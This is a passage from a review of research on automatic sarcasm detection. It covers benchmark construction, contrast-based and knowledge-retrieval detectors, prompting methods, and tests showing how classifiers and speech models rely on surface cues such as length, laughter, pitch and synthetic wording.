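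More recently, Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025) applied a much stricter filter to SARC to create a sarcasm task for *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, a benchmark of general reasoning. They started with SARC's balanced test set of 64,666 examples, many of which make sense only with the picture or article that people were discussing. They kept only examples with at least 100 characters and a reply. This left 679 examples, about 1% of the original set, and they drew 600 of these at random.

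Length is a crude filter. A long comment can still depend on last week's news, and a short one such as "Lovely weather" can be clearly sarcastic under a post about a flood. Kazemi and colleagues claim only that readers can understand most of the remaining examples without further context. The sample is peculiar because the people who wrote the sarcastic comments thought they needed a tag, while the benchmark's makers thought they were clear enough without more context.

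The benchmark presents comments in groups of three and gives credit only when a model labels all three correctly, so random guessing would score 12.5%. The best model in the original tests, from early 2025, scored 38.5%, which corresponds to about 73% accuracy on single comments if its three judgements were independent and equally reliable. Even a perfect score would mostly measure how well a model handles self-contained sarcasm.

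### Seven tones and a missing score

*Sarc7* (Gao, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) divides sarcasm more finely, by tone. Four annotators labelled sarcastic lines from an existing collection of television dialogue as self-deprecating, brooding, deadpan, polite, obnoxious, raging or manic. Lines without sarcasm formed an eighth class. Gemini 2.5 achieved the best macro F-score, 0.3664, when prompted to compare the emotion of the situation with the emotion of the line. A fifth person who relabelled the lines scored 0.6663 against the four annotators' labels.

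These types describe how a speaker sounds and feels. "Deadpan", for example, means a flat, emotionless delivery, which a model given only the text cannot hear. Models often chose "deadpan" when they were unsure. The types don't specify what a hearer must know, since a deadpan remark can be about the rain or about Ben. Sarc7 uses "context dependency" only as a setting in the prompts for writing new sarcastic lines. Gao and colleagues assigned it by intuition, high for deadpan and low for raging, and did not score it.

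None of these datasets has separate scores for irony that violates an expectation any reader would share and irony that depends on facts outside the text. The distinction between explicit and implicit incongruity comes closest, but Ghosh and colleagues did not score any detector separately on each kind. Loakman and colleagues sort examples by whether they rest on plain facts, social conventions or knowledge within a group, but they give only a few and include no test.

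iSarcasm already contains much of the material for such a score, because the authors of its 777 sarcastic tweets explained what they meant. A researcher could use the explanations to find the fact that each tweet leaves out, then compare readers who have that fact with readers who don't. The fact would have to come without the rest of the explanation, which gives the joke away. For the gambling tweet, that would mean telling readers that the bet would have paid 295,000 and leaving them to work out what the author thought of it.

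## Detection systems built on contrast and on background knowledge

A detector can miss the joke about Ben's five-minute job because it has both Ben's estimate and his record but fails to compare them, or because it has only the estimate. Some systems try to fix the first problem by computing a contrast from the text, and others try to fix the second by supplying facts that the text leaves out.

### Computing the clash

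Riloff, Qadir and colleagues (2013), in *Sarcasm as Contrast between a Positive Sentiment and Negative Situation*, observed that many sarcastic tweets follow a positive word such as "love" or "enjoy" with something undesirable. Their program flags tweets that put a positive phrase next to a negative situation. It learns these phrases from a collection of sarcastic tweets, starting with the word "love". Whatever follows "love" in such tweets is often unpleasant, so the algorithm collects those phrases as negative situations, uses them to find more positive phrases, and repeats the process.

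The rule works on tweets like "I love waking up with migraines". It misses "Lovely weather" unless the writer also mentions the rain, and it misses the remark about Ben because it contains neither kind of phrase.

A recent system called WM-SAR replaces the phrase lists with a language model. Inoshita and Mizuno (2025), in *World model inspired sarcasm reasoning with large language model agents*, divide the work among several "agents", which are separate calls to the same model with different instructions. For each text, the model (GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model) does four things:

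- It rates how positive the literal words are, from −1 to 1. Call this M.
- It guesses a typical setting for the text: who is talking to whom, where, and what has just happened.
- It rates how most people would evaluate that setting, from −1 to 1. Call this E.
- It rates from 0 to 1 how well the text fits a typical sarcastic intention. Call this T.

Ordinary arithmetic does the rest. The gap is

D = M − E

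and a second number, SD, is 1 if M and E differ in sign and 0 if they don't, with values within 0.05 of zero counting as neutral. A simple weighted classifier, called a logistic regression, then turns these signals into a probability:

P(sarcastic) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w·φ + b))

Here φ is the list of features, w holds their weights and b is a constant. The features are the size of the gap |D|, SD, T, and 21 others calculated from these, such as |D| × T. Inoshita and Mizuno use labelled texts to fit the weights and the probability above which a text counts as sarcastic.

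The first two rows of the table come from their paper. The other rows contain invented values that show how the arithmetic would apply to the two example remarks.

| Text | M | E | Size of gap | Signs differ? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere apology for interrupting a debate | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.50 | No |
| "A truly charming publication. Overflowing with the warmth of human goodness." (sarcastic) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | No |
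| "Lovely weather", alone | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | No |
| "Lovely weather", in a post that mentions the downpour | 0.80 | −0.60 | 1.40 | Yes |
| "Ben says it's a five-minute job", alone | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | No |
| The same, in a post saying that his last such job took until Thursday | 0.10 | −0.40 | 0.50 | Yes |

WM-SAR missed the sarcastic praise of the publication, and it would probably miss both remarks when they appear alone. Inoshita and Mizuno attribute the miss to a kind of sarcasm in which the literal meaning and the norm agree. But the writer presumably thought the publication was nasty, so with accurate information about it, the model would have found that the literal meaning and the norm clashed. Instead, it had to infer the setting from the praise, which suggests a setting that deserves praise.

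The gap was also larger for the sincere apology than for the sarcastic praise, so gap size alone would have ranked the two texts the wrong way round. Inoshita and Mizuno note that a large gap can also come from exaggeration, humour or deception, so they added the intention score. Using the absolute size of the gap also ignores its direction. "Terrible weather" in sunshine gets as large a gap as "Lovely weather" in a storm, although people find the first much harder to understand as irony.

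Inoshita and Mizuno removed the signals one at a time to see which mattered. Accuracy fell substantially on all three datasets without the intention score. It fell less without the size of the gap, and performance on tweets stayed close to that of the full system. Versions of the intention score also had the largest weights in the regression. Inoshita and Mizuno conclude that reasoning about the speaker's mind is the core of the system. However, the intention score comes from asking a language model how sarcastic the speaker's intention seems, which is close to asking whether the text is sarcastic. The ablation may show only that the system relies on the model's own unexplained judgment.

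The sign test contributes even less to detection than the theory suggests. Inoshita and Mizuno define sarcasm as a difference in sign between M and E, but the signs differed in only 24.5% of the texts that the system classified correctly and 28.6% of those it got wrong. About half of the texts in these datasets are sarcastic, so even if every text with differing signs were sarcastic, about half of the sarcastic texts would show no difference.

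WM-SAR's macro F-score was 0.750, averaged across two sets of posts from political debates and the tweets from the 2018 irony competition. GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.730 when prompted directly for an answer, and a trained BERT classifier scored 0.713. Each test set was a tenth of its dataset, so the gain over direct prompting is equivalent to roughly 26 texts out of 1,300. Some of that gain may come from a better-placed decision threshold, because WM-SAR learned from labelled texts and direct prompting used none.

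### Supplying what the text leaves out

Giving a detector more of the conversation can help it recognize sarcasm. Ghosh, Fabbri and Muresan (2018), in *Sarcasm Analysis using Conversation Context*, trained LSTMs, an older kind of neural network that reads text word by word, on replies with and without the message that each reply answered. When the network read the reply in light of the earlier message, the F-score for sarcastic replies rose from 0.671 to 0.733 in debate posts and from 0.652 to 0.763 on Twitter.

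Ghosh and colleagues then found that some of the remaining errors came from missing background knowledge. In an argument about same-sex marriage, one user mocks the other side's reading of "equal protection" in the 14th Amendment to the US Constitution, and neither user explains what the amendment says. Some sarcastic Reddit posts depended on knowledge such as how a footballer had been playing lately. They did not report how many errors were of this kind. The networks also missed sarcasm in long posts, in slang, and in jokes that needed arithmetic, such as one about a mother who has been 39 for the last 39 years.

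RAM-SD, a newer system, treats sarcasm based on expectation and sarcasm based on knowledge as separate kinds. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) run it on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The system first searches a store of labelled posts for the three sarcastic and three non-sarcastic ones most similar to the new text, and the model writes a short explanation of each label. The model then chooses one of three plans.

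| Plan | Intended for | Analyses |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation violation | Contradictions and breaches of what people would normally say | Literal meaning, expectations, incongruity, rhetoric |
| Knowledge-dependent | Texts that mention specific people, events or organisations | Literal meaning, background knowledge, fit between the text and that knowledge, rhetoric |
| Simple irony | Obvious irony in fewer than 15 words | Mainly rhetoric |

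Finally, the model combines the analyses into a probability, a label and an explanation.

The "retrieval" in RAM-SD's full name refers only to retrieving labelled posts, not to looking up facts. Its knowledge agent prompts GPT-4o to identify the people and events in the text and recall what the public thinks of them, so the agent can supply only what GPT-4o learned in training.

"Lovely weather" is short and would probably go to the simple irony plan. The prompt would then contain a stock phrase and six similar posts, but no mention of the rain. If the most similar posts were complaints about the weather, the model might well answer "sarcastic", and it would give the same answer on a sunny day. The remark about Ben names a person, so it might go to the knowledge-dependent plan. GPT-4o has no information about this Ben, so at best it would give the right label but misidentify the joke's target.

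RAM-SD averaged a macro F-score of 0.777 over four datasets, compared with 0.678 for asking GPT-4o directly. Zhou and colleagues then removed one component at a time.

| Component removed | Average F-score | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.777 | |
| Choice of plan | 0.745 | 0.033 |
| Incongruity agent | 0.747 | 0.031 |
| Retrieval of labelled posts | 0.751 | 0.027 |
| Rhetoric agent | 0.752 | 0.026 |
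| Knowledge agent | 0.753 | 0.024 |

The knowledge agent seems to matter least, but each score has a margin of about 0.01, so the ranking is uncertain. The averages also include texts whose plans never use the knowledge agent. Zhou and colleagues did not report separate scores for each plan, which would have shown how well the system handles sarcasm that needs outside facts. RAM-SD scored highest on the 2018 competition's test set, from which the organisers had removed such cases.

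On that test set of 784 tweets, RAM-SD's accuracy was 86.3%, and 97.4% of its errors were false alarms. It called about 105 sincere tweets sarcastic and missed about three sarcastic ones. Zhou and colleagues trace one false alarm to retrieval. The new tweet commented on people who refer to themselves in the plural, and the system retrieved mocking tweets that looked similar because they also mentioned other accounts. The planner then described the new tweet as "indirect mockery". Nothing in the system's design made any agent question the others, and the later agents agreed with the planner. The system gave sarcasm a probability of 0.85.

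### Searching the web

Other researchers have let a model look up facts itself. Singh, Srirag and Joshi (2025), in *Nek Minit*, tested this on sarcasm in Australian and Indian English, where local slang and expectations can mislead an outsider. They suggest that speakers of Indian English may not recognize the sarcasm in "The sun is out and I am at work yay". The difficulty there would come from different expectations, since sunshine is not a treat everywhere.

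Gemma, a Google model with 12 billion parameters, was asked to explain the sarcasm in 150 sarcastic texts from each variety. It could also answer that a text was not sarcastic or that more context was needed. In one version of the test, the model could identify what it didn't know and search the web before answering.

| Answer | Indian, no search | Indian, search | Australian, no search | Australian, search |
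|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs context | 43 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| Not sarcastic | 18 | 18 | 36 | 36 |

Search almost eliminated the requests for context but did not reduce the number of texts that the model wrongly took as sincere. This is probably because a model searches when it detects that it lacks information. The stranger who hears the remark about Ben doesn't notice anything missing, because the sentence makes sense as an estimate. Even when a model does detect a gap, search can't always fill it. A search would show who Tim Henman is but would find nothing about Ben's repairs.

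Every text in this test was sarcastic, so a model that always answered "sarcastic" would have had a perfect score. The results therefore can't show whether search also makes a model suspect sarcasm in sincere remarks. On 150 sarcastic texts in standard American English, search lowered Gemma's accuracy from 97% to 93%.

### Asking better questions

A simpler approach is to change only the prompt. In 2024, many researchers believed that prompted language models were worse at sarcasm than trained classifiers, and that asking them to reason step by step made them worse still. *SarcasmBench* (Zhang, Zou and colleagues, 2024) provided much of the evidence by testing 11 language models on six datasets. The best of them, GPT-4 Turbo, had an average F-score of 0.645 when asked only for a label, while RoBERTa, a trained classifier, averaged 0.725. Adding two labelled examples to the prompt raised GPT-4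 Turbo's score to 0.684, but examples with worked reasoning gave only 0.647. Zhang and colleagues suggested that people recognise sarcasm intuitively and as a whole, not through a chain of logical steps.

The gap between the two kinds of system was probably smaller than these scores suggest. In one test set, only about one text in eight was sarcastic. If RoBERTa's reported precision and recall were for the sarcastic texts alone, its accuracy would be about 91%, but the reported accuracy is 79%. RoBERTa's figures therefore seem to be averages over sarcastic and sincere texts, while GPT-4's match scores for the sarcastic texts alone. Scoring only the sarcastic texts gives a much lower F-score when sarcasm is rare. Accuracy avoids this problem, and averaged over the six datasets it was 78% for RoBERTa, 72% for GPT-4 with a plain question and 77% for GPT-4 with two examples.

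Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Sarcasm Detection A Step-by-Step Reasoning Process in Large Language Models?*, tested the idea about intuition with a set of four methods called SarcasmCue. Chain of contradiction turns Riloff's contrast into a prompt that has the model identify the surface sentiment, work out the true intention, and check whether they match. The other three methods use a list of ten cues. Four are linguistic, such as keywords and punctuation; three are contextual, such as common knowledge; and three are emotional, such as emojis. In graph of cues, the model picks one cue after another until it is 95% confident. In bagging of cues, it judges the text several times using random subsets of the cues, then takes the majority answer. Tensor of cues combines the cues mathematically inside the model and must be trained on labelled examples.

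| Prompt | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 0.678 | 0.733 |
| General step-by-step reasoning | 0.557 | 0.726 |
| Chain of contradiction | 0.707 | 0.747 |
| Graph of cues | 0.670 | 0.730 |
| Bagging of cues | 0.668 | 0.703 |

The scores are average macro F-scores over four datasets. General step-by-step reasoning greatly lowered GPT-4o's score, but three steps designed for sarcasm raised it, so the problem may be the choice of steps rather than step-by-step reasoning itself. On two smaller models, tensor of cues did far better than any prompt. This is weak evidence about intuition, because tensor of cues was the only method trained on labelled texts.

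Most of the difficulty in chain of contradiction is in working out what the sentence "really means", and the comparison that follows is easy. For the remark about Ben, a model can work out the meaning only if it already has information about his repairs.

Yao and colleagues also tried to measure how much each kind of cue contributes by telling the models to ignore linguistic, emotional or contextual cues, one kind at a time. In all five combinations of model and method, ignoring linguistic cues lowered the score more than ignoring contextual ones. The largest effect was on Claude with bagging of cues, where the average fell from 0.703 to 0.503 without linguistic cues but only to 0.674 without contextual ones. These results suggest but don't establish that models detect sarcasm mostly from wording.

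The experiment can't support that conclusion, because the researchers only told the model to ignore the cues. It still read every word, and the instruction couldn't erase its common knowledge. Being told to judge a sentence without using linguistic information is also so odd that confusion might explain part of the drop. With graph of cues, Claude's scores barely changed whichever cues it had to ignore (0.728 to 0.732, against 0.730 with all of them), so it may have kept using them all. A better test would change the texts, for example by rewording a remark to remove its exclamation marks and stock phrases, or by deleting the sentence that mentions the rain.

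*Pragmatic Metacognitive Prompting Improves LLM Performance on Sarcasm Detection* (Lee, Fong and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that prompts the model twice. In the first step, the model summarises the conversation and answers six questions about the remark: what it implies, what it takes for granted, what the speaker hopes to achieve, whether its tone is positive or negative, whether the speaker is pretending, and how the literal and implied meanings differ. In the second, the model reconsiders these answers and decides whether the remark is sarcastic. The questions draw on linguistic theories, including Clark and Gerrig's pretense theory and echoic reminder theory.

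Compared with a plain question, this raised GPT-4o's macro F-score from 0.632 to 0.832 on the 2018 competition's tweets and from 0.658 to 0.777 on television dialogue. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose slightly on the tweets, from 0.751 to 0.767, and fell on the dialogue, from 0.748 to 0.717. Lee and colleagues took the plain-question scores from Yao and colleagues and did not test the six questions separately, so the improvement could come from the theories, the second look, or different wording.

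Singh and colleagues also tried this kind of prompt on Gemma, and it worked better than web search. It cut the "not sarcastic" answers from 18 to 1 for Indian English and from 36 to 4 for Australian English, without giving the model any new facts. Either Gemma already had most of the knowledge it needed and the questions prompted it to use it, or questions about pretense and hidden meaning made it more likely to call any text sarcastic. A test with only sarcastic texts can't show which explanation is right.

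### Does a better score mean better understanding?

The scores depend heavily on how each team runs its experiments. On the same 784 tweets, Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo was 76% accurate when asked a plain question, while Yao and colleagues found that the newer GPT-4o was 64% accurate. CAF-I, a rival multi-agent system, averaged 0.763 in Zhou and colleagues' tests, close behind RAM-SD. In Inoshita and Mizuno's tests, which used a different underlying model and only three datasets, it averaged 0.643, well below the score for a plain question. These differences are larger than WM-SAR's advantage over a plain question, so small gains are weak evidence of understanding.

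Another possible source of RAM-SD's larger gain is its labelled examples, which show the model what a dataset's annotators tend to call sarcastic. Retrieval raised the F-score on the competition's tweets from 0.809 to 0.871 but left it at 0.693 on television dialogue. If retrieval improved the model's grasp of sarcasm in general, it should probably have helped with the dialogue too. Zhou and colleagues instead suggest that text retrieval cannot make up for the missing tone of voice and facial expressions.

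Explanations are harder to get right by luck. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4o grade explanations on a five-point scale, and it gave those from RAM-SD 4.43 and those from a plain GPT-4o prompt 3.20. But GPT-4o also wrote both sets, and the grades covered qualities such as coherence and specificity, which an explanation can have even when it confidently misreads the text.

Singh and colleagues compared Gemma's explanations of sarcasm with a better standard, the explanations that an Australian and an Indian annotator wrote for texts from their own countries. GPT-4o graded the match from 0 to 5. For Indian English, the average rose from 2.62 with a plain question to 3.31 with web search and 3.76 with the pragmatic prompt. Much of this rise comes from the extra texts that Gemma recognised as sarcastic. If missed texts scored 0 and the grades for the others stayed the same, the newly recognised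 texts scored about 2.7 on average with search and 3.6 with the pragmatic prompt. A model that had only become readier to say "sarcastic" would have scored lower on them, so Gemma probably understood a good part of what it had previously missed.

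## Tests of whether detectors rely on surface cues

A sarcasm detector can score well by relying on a shortcut, a surface cue that predicts the label in one dataset but fails outside it. Suppose a researcher collects posts containing "lovely weather" during a wet month, when nearly all of them are complaints. A classifier trained on these posts can learn to label the phrase sarcastic without learning anything about rain. It will do well on other posts from that month and badly on posts from a heatwave.

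People also use surface cues to detect sarcasm, so a detector's use of them is not in itself a mistake. *What Makes Synthetic Speech Sound Sarcastic* (2026) independently varied the speed, pitch variation and loudness of computer-generated speech. Loudness had the most influence on how sarcastic the speech sounded to human listeners, while an AI model judging the same recordings gave more weight to speed. A cue becomes a problem when a detector keeps relying on it after it stops correlating with sarcasm.

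Test data from the same source as the training data can't reveal a detector's reliance on a surface cue, because the cue works equally well in both. Researchers can instead train a classifier on one source and test it on another, change a single cue, or check which signals correlate with a model's answers. These methods can also mislead, because a classifier may fail on a new source where people are sarcastic in a different way, and editing a cue may change what the speaker seems to mean.

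### Moving a classifier to another dataset

In *Generalizable Sarcasm Detection Is Just Around The Corner, Of Course!*, Jang and Frassinelli (2024) trained three small classifiers (BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa) on each of four datasets and tested them on the other three. The datasets were their own Conversational Sarcasm Corpus; MUStARD, which has 690 scenes from sitcoms such as *Friends*; Sarcasm Corpus V2, which has 9,386 posts from debate forums; and a set of tweets labelled by the people who wrote them. The table gives BERT's F-scores when it saw only the remark itself. The conversation labels came from observers.

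| Trained on | Tested on conversations | Tested on sitcoms | Tested on debate posts | Tested on tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Sitcoms | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Debate posts | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| Tweets | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.59 |

Half of the texts in each set were sarcastic, so random guessing would score about 0.50. Eight of the twelve transfers did no better than chance. The classifier trained on debate posts had the best score on its own kind of text but scored below chance on every other kind.

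To find out what BERT had learned from each dataset, Jang and Frassinelli compared the vocabulary of two groups of sarcastic texts: those that only the classifier trained on that dataset had caught, and those that only the other classifiers had caught. Training on debate posts helped BERT catch sarcasm in texts full of anger, swearing and online slang. Training on sitcoms helped with talk of family and achievement, which they suspect reflects the characters of *The Big Bang Theory*, and training on conversations helped with words of agreement and exclamations such as "oh my god".

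A classifier that treats achievement as a cue seems to be using a shortcut, since nothing about the topic is sarcastic. Anger is less clear, because sarcasm in debate forums really is aggressive, and a classifier that looks for anger has learned something true about one kind of sarcasm. Jang and Frassinelli likewise attribute the poor transfer to the variety of sarcasm itself, but their experiment can't distinguish that explanation from shortcuts. Training BERT on all the datasets together gave an average of 0.71, but this doesn't settle the question, because the classifier could have learned each dataset's own cues.

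Some of the failures occurred because the classifiers had learned almost nothing, not because they had learned a shortcut. RoBERTa and DeBERTa scored no more than 0.44 even on sitcoms and tweets from the datasets they had trained on. The sitcom training set had only about 440 lines, and each classifier went through it twice.

### Length

Text length is one of the simplest shortcuts a detector can use. Haroon (2026), in *When Benchmarks Mislead*, tested for it in both fake news and sarcasm detection, using another small trained classifier, XLM-RoBERTa. The clearest case is a collection of Urdu news in which fake articles average 117 words and real ones 35. Haroon trained the classifier on this collection and tested it on a second one, where both kinds of article average 160 to 170 words. It labeled 99.7% of the articles fake, although half were real.

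Haroon reports this result as a macro F-score of 0.005, but the counts show that 0.005 is the F-score for real articles alone. The macro score is about 0.34, roughly what a program would get by giving the same answer every time. That is still a collapse, but it is uncertain whether article length caused it. When Haroon cut all the articles in the first collection to 50 words, the score there fell only from 0.929 to 0.922, so the classifier could do well without most of the difference in length. Testing the classifier trained on shortened articles on the second collection would have shown whether length caused the collapse, but Haroon did not do this. The two collections also differ in subject, since one is mostly about politics and the other has a lot of cricket and entertainment.

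Haroon's sarcasm classifier seems not to have relied on post length alone. It was trained on debate posts from Sarcasm Corpus V2, where sarcastic posts average 42 words and the others 56. A classifier that had learned only that short posts are sarcastic would have labelled nearly every tweet sarcastic, since tweets average about 14 words. Haroon's classifier instead had a macro F-score of 0.642 on tweets from the 2018 irony competition, compared with 0.688 when trained on the tweets themselves. Most of what it could learn about irony in tweets was therefore also available from debate posts. Jang and Frassinelli found much worse transfer from the same posts to a different set of tweets, possibly because the people who wrote those tweets labelled them, while observers labelled both of Haroon's datasets.

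Haroon also reports a score of 0.004 for the opposite direction, from tweets to debate posts, and describes it as a collapse that recurred over several attempts. But in the limitations section, Haroon says the result is missing because a technical error stopped the run. Length therefore remains a plausible shortcut in sarcasm detection, though Haroon has shown a likely case of it only in fake news detection.

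### Laughter and familiar characters

Sitcoms contain a more obvious cue, the canned laughter that producers often add after a joke. A model that hears the recording can use this laughter to find the sarcasm, because someone who already knew the line was funny added it.

Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Conditional Information Bottleneck for Multimodal Fusion*, tested SpeechPrompt v2, a specialised speech model rather than a general assistant, on MUStARD++, an enlarged version of MUStARD with 1,202 lines. They ran the test with and without trimming each clip to start at the first word and end at the last, which removed the laughter that followed. With trimming, the model's F-score fell from 0.735 to 0.436 and its accuracy from 78% to 63%.

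If half of the test lines were sarcastic, these scores imply that the model found about 60% of the sarcastic lines before trimming and 29% afterwards, while wrongly flagging about 3% of the sincere lines in both cases. The removal of laughter is the most likely explanation for most of the drop, but trimming also removes any telling silence or sigh after the last word, which may account for some of it.

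One of two other giveaways that Wang and colleagues found in MUStARD++ is who is speaking. Some characters, such as Sheldon in *The Big Bang Theory*, are sarcastic far more often than others, and a statistical test put the probability of so strong a link between character and label arising by chance at well under one in a billion. Systems that are given the speaker's identity can exploit this link. People reasonably do the same when they suspect that a colleague who jokes constantly is joking again. But people can learn the habits of new speakers, while a classifier that has memorised Sheldon's name cannot use it to judge anyone outside the cast.

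The dataset also labels each line with two emotions, one on the surface and one underneath. They differ in 99% of the sarcastic lines and 5% of the sincere ones. Such a mismatch is nearly the definition of sarcasm, so training a system on both labels nearly gives it the answer, using information it would not have in ordinary use.

### Sarcasm written by machines

Researchers increasingly use language models to write examples of sarcasm, because human-written examples are scarce and hard to label. In *Generating Faithful Synthetic Data with Large Language Models*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) warned that generated text often differs systematically from the real text it is meant to imitate. They tried three ways to make generated examples more like real ones, using sarcasm detection as a case study.

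Mahato, Mishra and Ghosh (2026), in *LLMs in Sarcasm Detection?*, found that the large language models they tested were almost perfectly accurate on synthetic sarcasm but no better than random guessing on sarcasm produced by people. They conclude that the models were recognising the unusually predictable wording of generated text and were "semantically blind" to the cues that make something ironic. They support this with an analysis of the models' hidden states (the lists of numbers a model computes internally as it processes a text), measurements of the texts' entropy (how unpredictable the wording is), and interventions on the suspected cause to see whether the models' answers changed.

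The three methods make up for each other's weaknesses. A difference in hidden states or entropy could be a side effect of real understanding, whereas an intervention tests whether the signal affects the answer. Predictable wording can reveal the label only if it differs between the sarcastic and sincere examples, which can easily happen if different prompts or writers produce them.

A later image benchmark, PragMatch, is an extreme example. Its sarcastic captions come from real tweets, while language models wrote the others. A small BERT classifier that saw the captions but not the images separated the two groups with 99.6% accuracy.

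The collapse that Mahato and colleagues describe is strong evidence against using synthetic benchmarks alone, but it doesn't show that language models in general can't detect irony. With Lee and colleagues' prompt, GPT-4o did far better than chance on tweets that people had written. That result could depend on other shortcuts, but not on the predictable wording of machine-written text.

### Flattened voices and blurred words

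A general model isn't trained on a single dataset, so researchers usually test it for shortcuts by altering the test material rather than switching datasets. Speech suits this method because researchers can change the delivery of a line without changing its words.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CLASH*, made four versions of each spoken line: the original, one that kept the words but flattened the delivery by evening out the pitch and loudness, one that kept the melody of the voice but blurred the sounds until the words were hard to make out, and one with both changes. The lines came from MUStARD, in English, and CMMA, a collection of Mandarin conversations. They tested Qwen3-Omni, a general model from Alibaba that accepts sound, and compared it with small classifiers, including one trained only on the Mandarin lines, using features from a speech model called WavLM.

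The table lists each model's AUROC, the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen sarcastic line a higher sarcasm score than a randomly chosen sincere one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Version | Qwen3-Omni, English | Qwen3-Omni, Mandarin | Small classifier, English | Small classifier, Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.775 | 0.734 | 0.612 | 0.584 |
| Words kept, delivery flattened | 0.669 | 0.688 | 0.571 | 0.521 |
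| Delivery kept, words blurred | 0.370 | 0.549 | 0.568 | 0.499 |
| Both flattened and blurred | 0.343 | 0.471 | 0.442 | 0.502 |

Qwen3-Omni relied mainly on the words. When they were blurred, it labeled every line sincere in both languages. The small classifier performed poorly throughout, so its scores are little evidence of which signal it used.

Random guessing would score about 0.5, and Sun and colleagues traced the scores far below that largely to the length of the lines. Sarcastic lines in MUStARD last 5.8 seconds on average and sincere ones 4.5, so duration alone gives an AUROC of 0.66. Qwen3-Omni gave lower sarcasm scores to longer stretches of unintelligible speech, so it tended to rank sarcastic lines below sincere ones. After Sun and colleagues corrected for duration, the advantage of words over delivery in English shrank from 0.299 to 0.135 but remained clearly above zero. The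 Mandarin figure barely changed.

Canned laughter doesn't explain the advantage. Sun and colleagues also had a speech synthesiser read the transcripts in a neutral voice, which removes any laughter, and Qwen3-Omni scored 0.687 on the English lines. It scored higher on the original recordings, so delivery mattered somewhat, but in Mandarin most of that difference disappeared when they compared lines only within the same conversation.

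CLASH can't show whether Qwen3-Omni understood the words or reacted to familiar sarcastic phrases. Words and delivery are also hard to separate cleanly, since the flattened version keeps the original timing and pauses. People did not judge the altered lines for sarcasm, so they too might fail to detect it in a voice whose words they couldn't make out.

### Raising the pitch

Delivery may matter more when the model can also read the words. In *When Models Hear What They Expect*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave two versions of Qwen-Omni transcripts of lines from MUStARD++ and Chinese stand-up comedy, with and without the recordings, which had been filtered to remove audience laughter and other noise. For the larger model, Qwen3-Omni, adding the recording raised the share of all lines wrongly labeled sarcastic by 9.8 percentage points in English and 8.6 in Mandarin.

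The abstract says that audio did not improve detection of real sarcasm, but the detailed results contradict this. With audio, Qwen3-Omni caught more sarcastic lines, an increase equal to 7.5% of all lines in English and 9.7% in Mandarin. Its total errors rose slightly in English and fell slightly in Mandarin, so audio mostly made the model more likely to label a line sarcastic.

Chen and colleagues then compared the sound of real sarcasm with that of the false alarms, the sincere lines that the models mistook for sarcasm. In the English sitcoms, sarcastic lines had louder peaks, lower pitch and longer duration than sincere ones, while the false alarms had higher pitch and more pauses than other sincere lines. In Mandarin, real sarcasm had more total pause time and more rises and falls in pitch, while the false alarms had a higher average pitch and more irregular pauses. The models seemed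 to rely on general features of expressive speech that don't match sarcasm in either language.

Chen and colleagues took sincere lines that the models had judged correctly, raised the pitch by about 9% and lengthened the pauses, without changing the words. The two Qwen models then called 34% to 61% of the English lines and 19% to 41% of the Mandarin lines sarcastic. The highest rate, 60.5%, came from Qwen3-Omni when it had the transcript and a muffled recording that preserved only melody and rhythm. Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview changed its judgment on 5% to 17% of the lines after the same edits. Reversing the edits on lines that had been wrongly judged sarcastic corrected 30% to 56% of those judgments.

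These results show that pitch and pauses affect the models' answers, but it is less clear whether the answers were wrong. Speakers can use tone to make a remark sarcastic, so a sincere line may no longer sound sincere when its delivery changes. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which English listeners rated speech as more sarcastic when it was longer and its pitch had changed. They checked the edited recordings with automatic measures of intelligibility and sound quality, but the main experiment included no listener ratings. Their measurements of real sarcasm partly address this concern, because raising the pitch of an English line makes it less like the actors' sarcastic speech in these sitcoms. However, the actors were performing for an audience, and other studies have found conflicting results on whether English speakers raise or lower their pitch for sarcasm.

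These results are consistent with the CLASH results. Qwen3-Omni almost never reported sarcasm in either study when it had only the melody of a voice, but it did when an expressive voice accompanied plain words. In one explanation, it described a high-pitched, drawn-out tone as a "clear contradiction between words and tone". The model appears to treat a mismatch between words and tone as a sign of sarcasm, which is a crude version of the clash that theorists from Grice to Attardo start from. It cannot reliably tell a mocking voice from an excited one.

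### One image with three captions

In *PragMatch*, Mukhametsharip, Demberg and Suresh (2026) tested whether models mistake any mismatch between an image and its caption for sarcasm. They took 1,000 images that people had posted with sarcastic captions and gave each image two more captions. One describes the image literally. The other describes a different but similar-looking image, so it clashes with the picture without making a point. A model that understands sarcasm should accept only the original caption as sarcastic.

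The study tested four general models that accept images, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using a plain question and a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. The table gives the percentage of captions of each kind that each model called sarcastic. The last column gives the percentage of images for which the model got all three captions right. Guessing would score 12.5%. Two people judged 400 of the captions for comparison.

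| Judge | Sarcastic caption | Mismatched caption | Literal caption | All three right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5, plain | 8 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| InternVL2.5, reasoning | 65 | 60 | 17 | 23 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, plain | 14 | 1 | 15 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, reasoning | 71 | 39 | 42 | 26 |
| LLaVA-1.6, plain | 63 | 14 | 57 | 19 |
| LLaVA-1.6, reasoning | 97 | 70 | 62 | 17 |
| Idefics2, plain | 10 | 3 | 61 | 3 |
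| Idefics2, reasoning | 57 | 41 | 53 | 16 |
| People | 72 | 0 | 7 | 68 |

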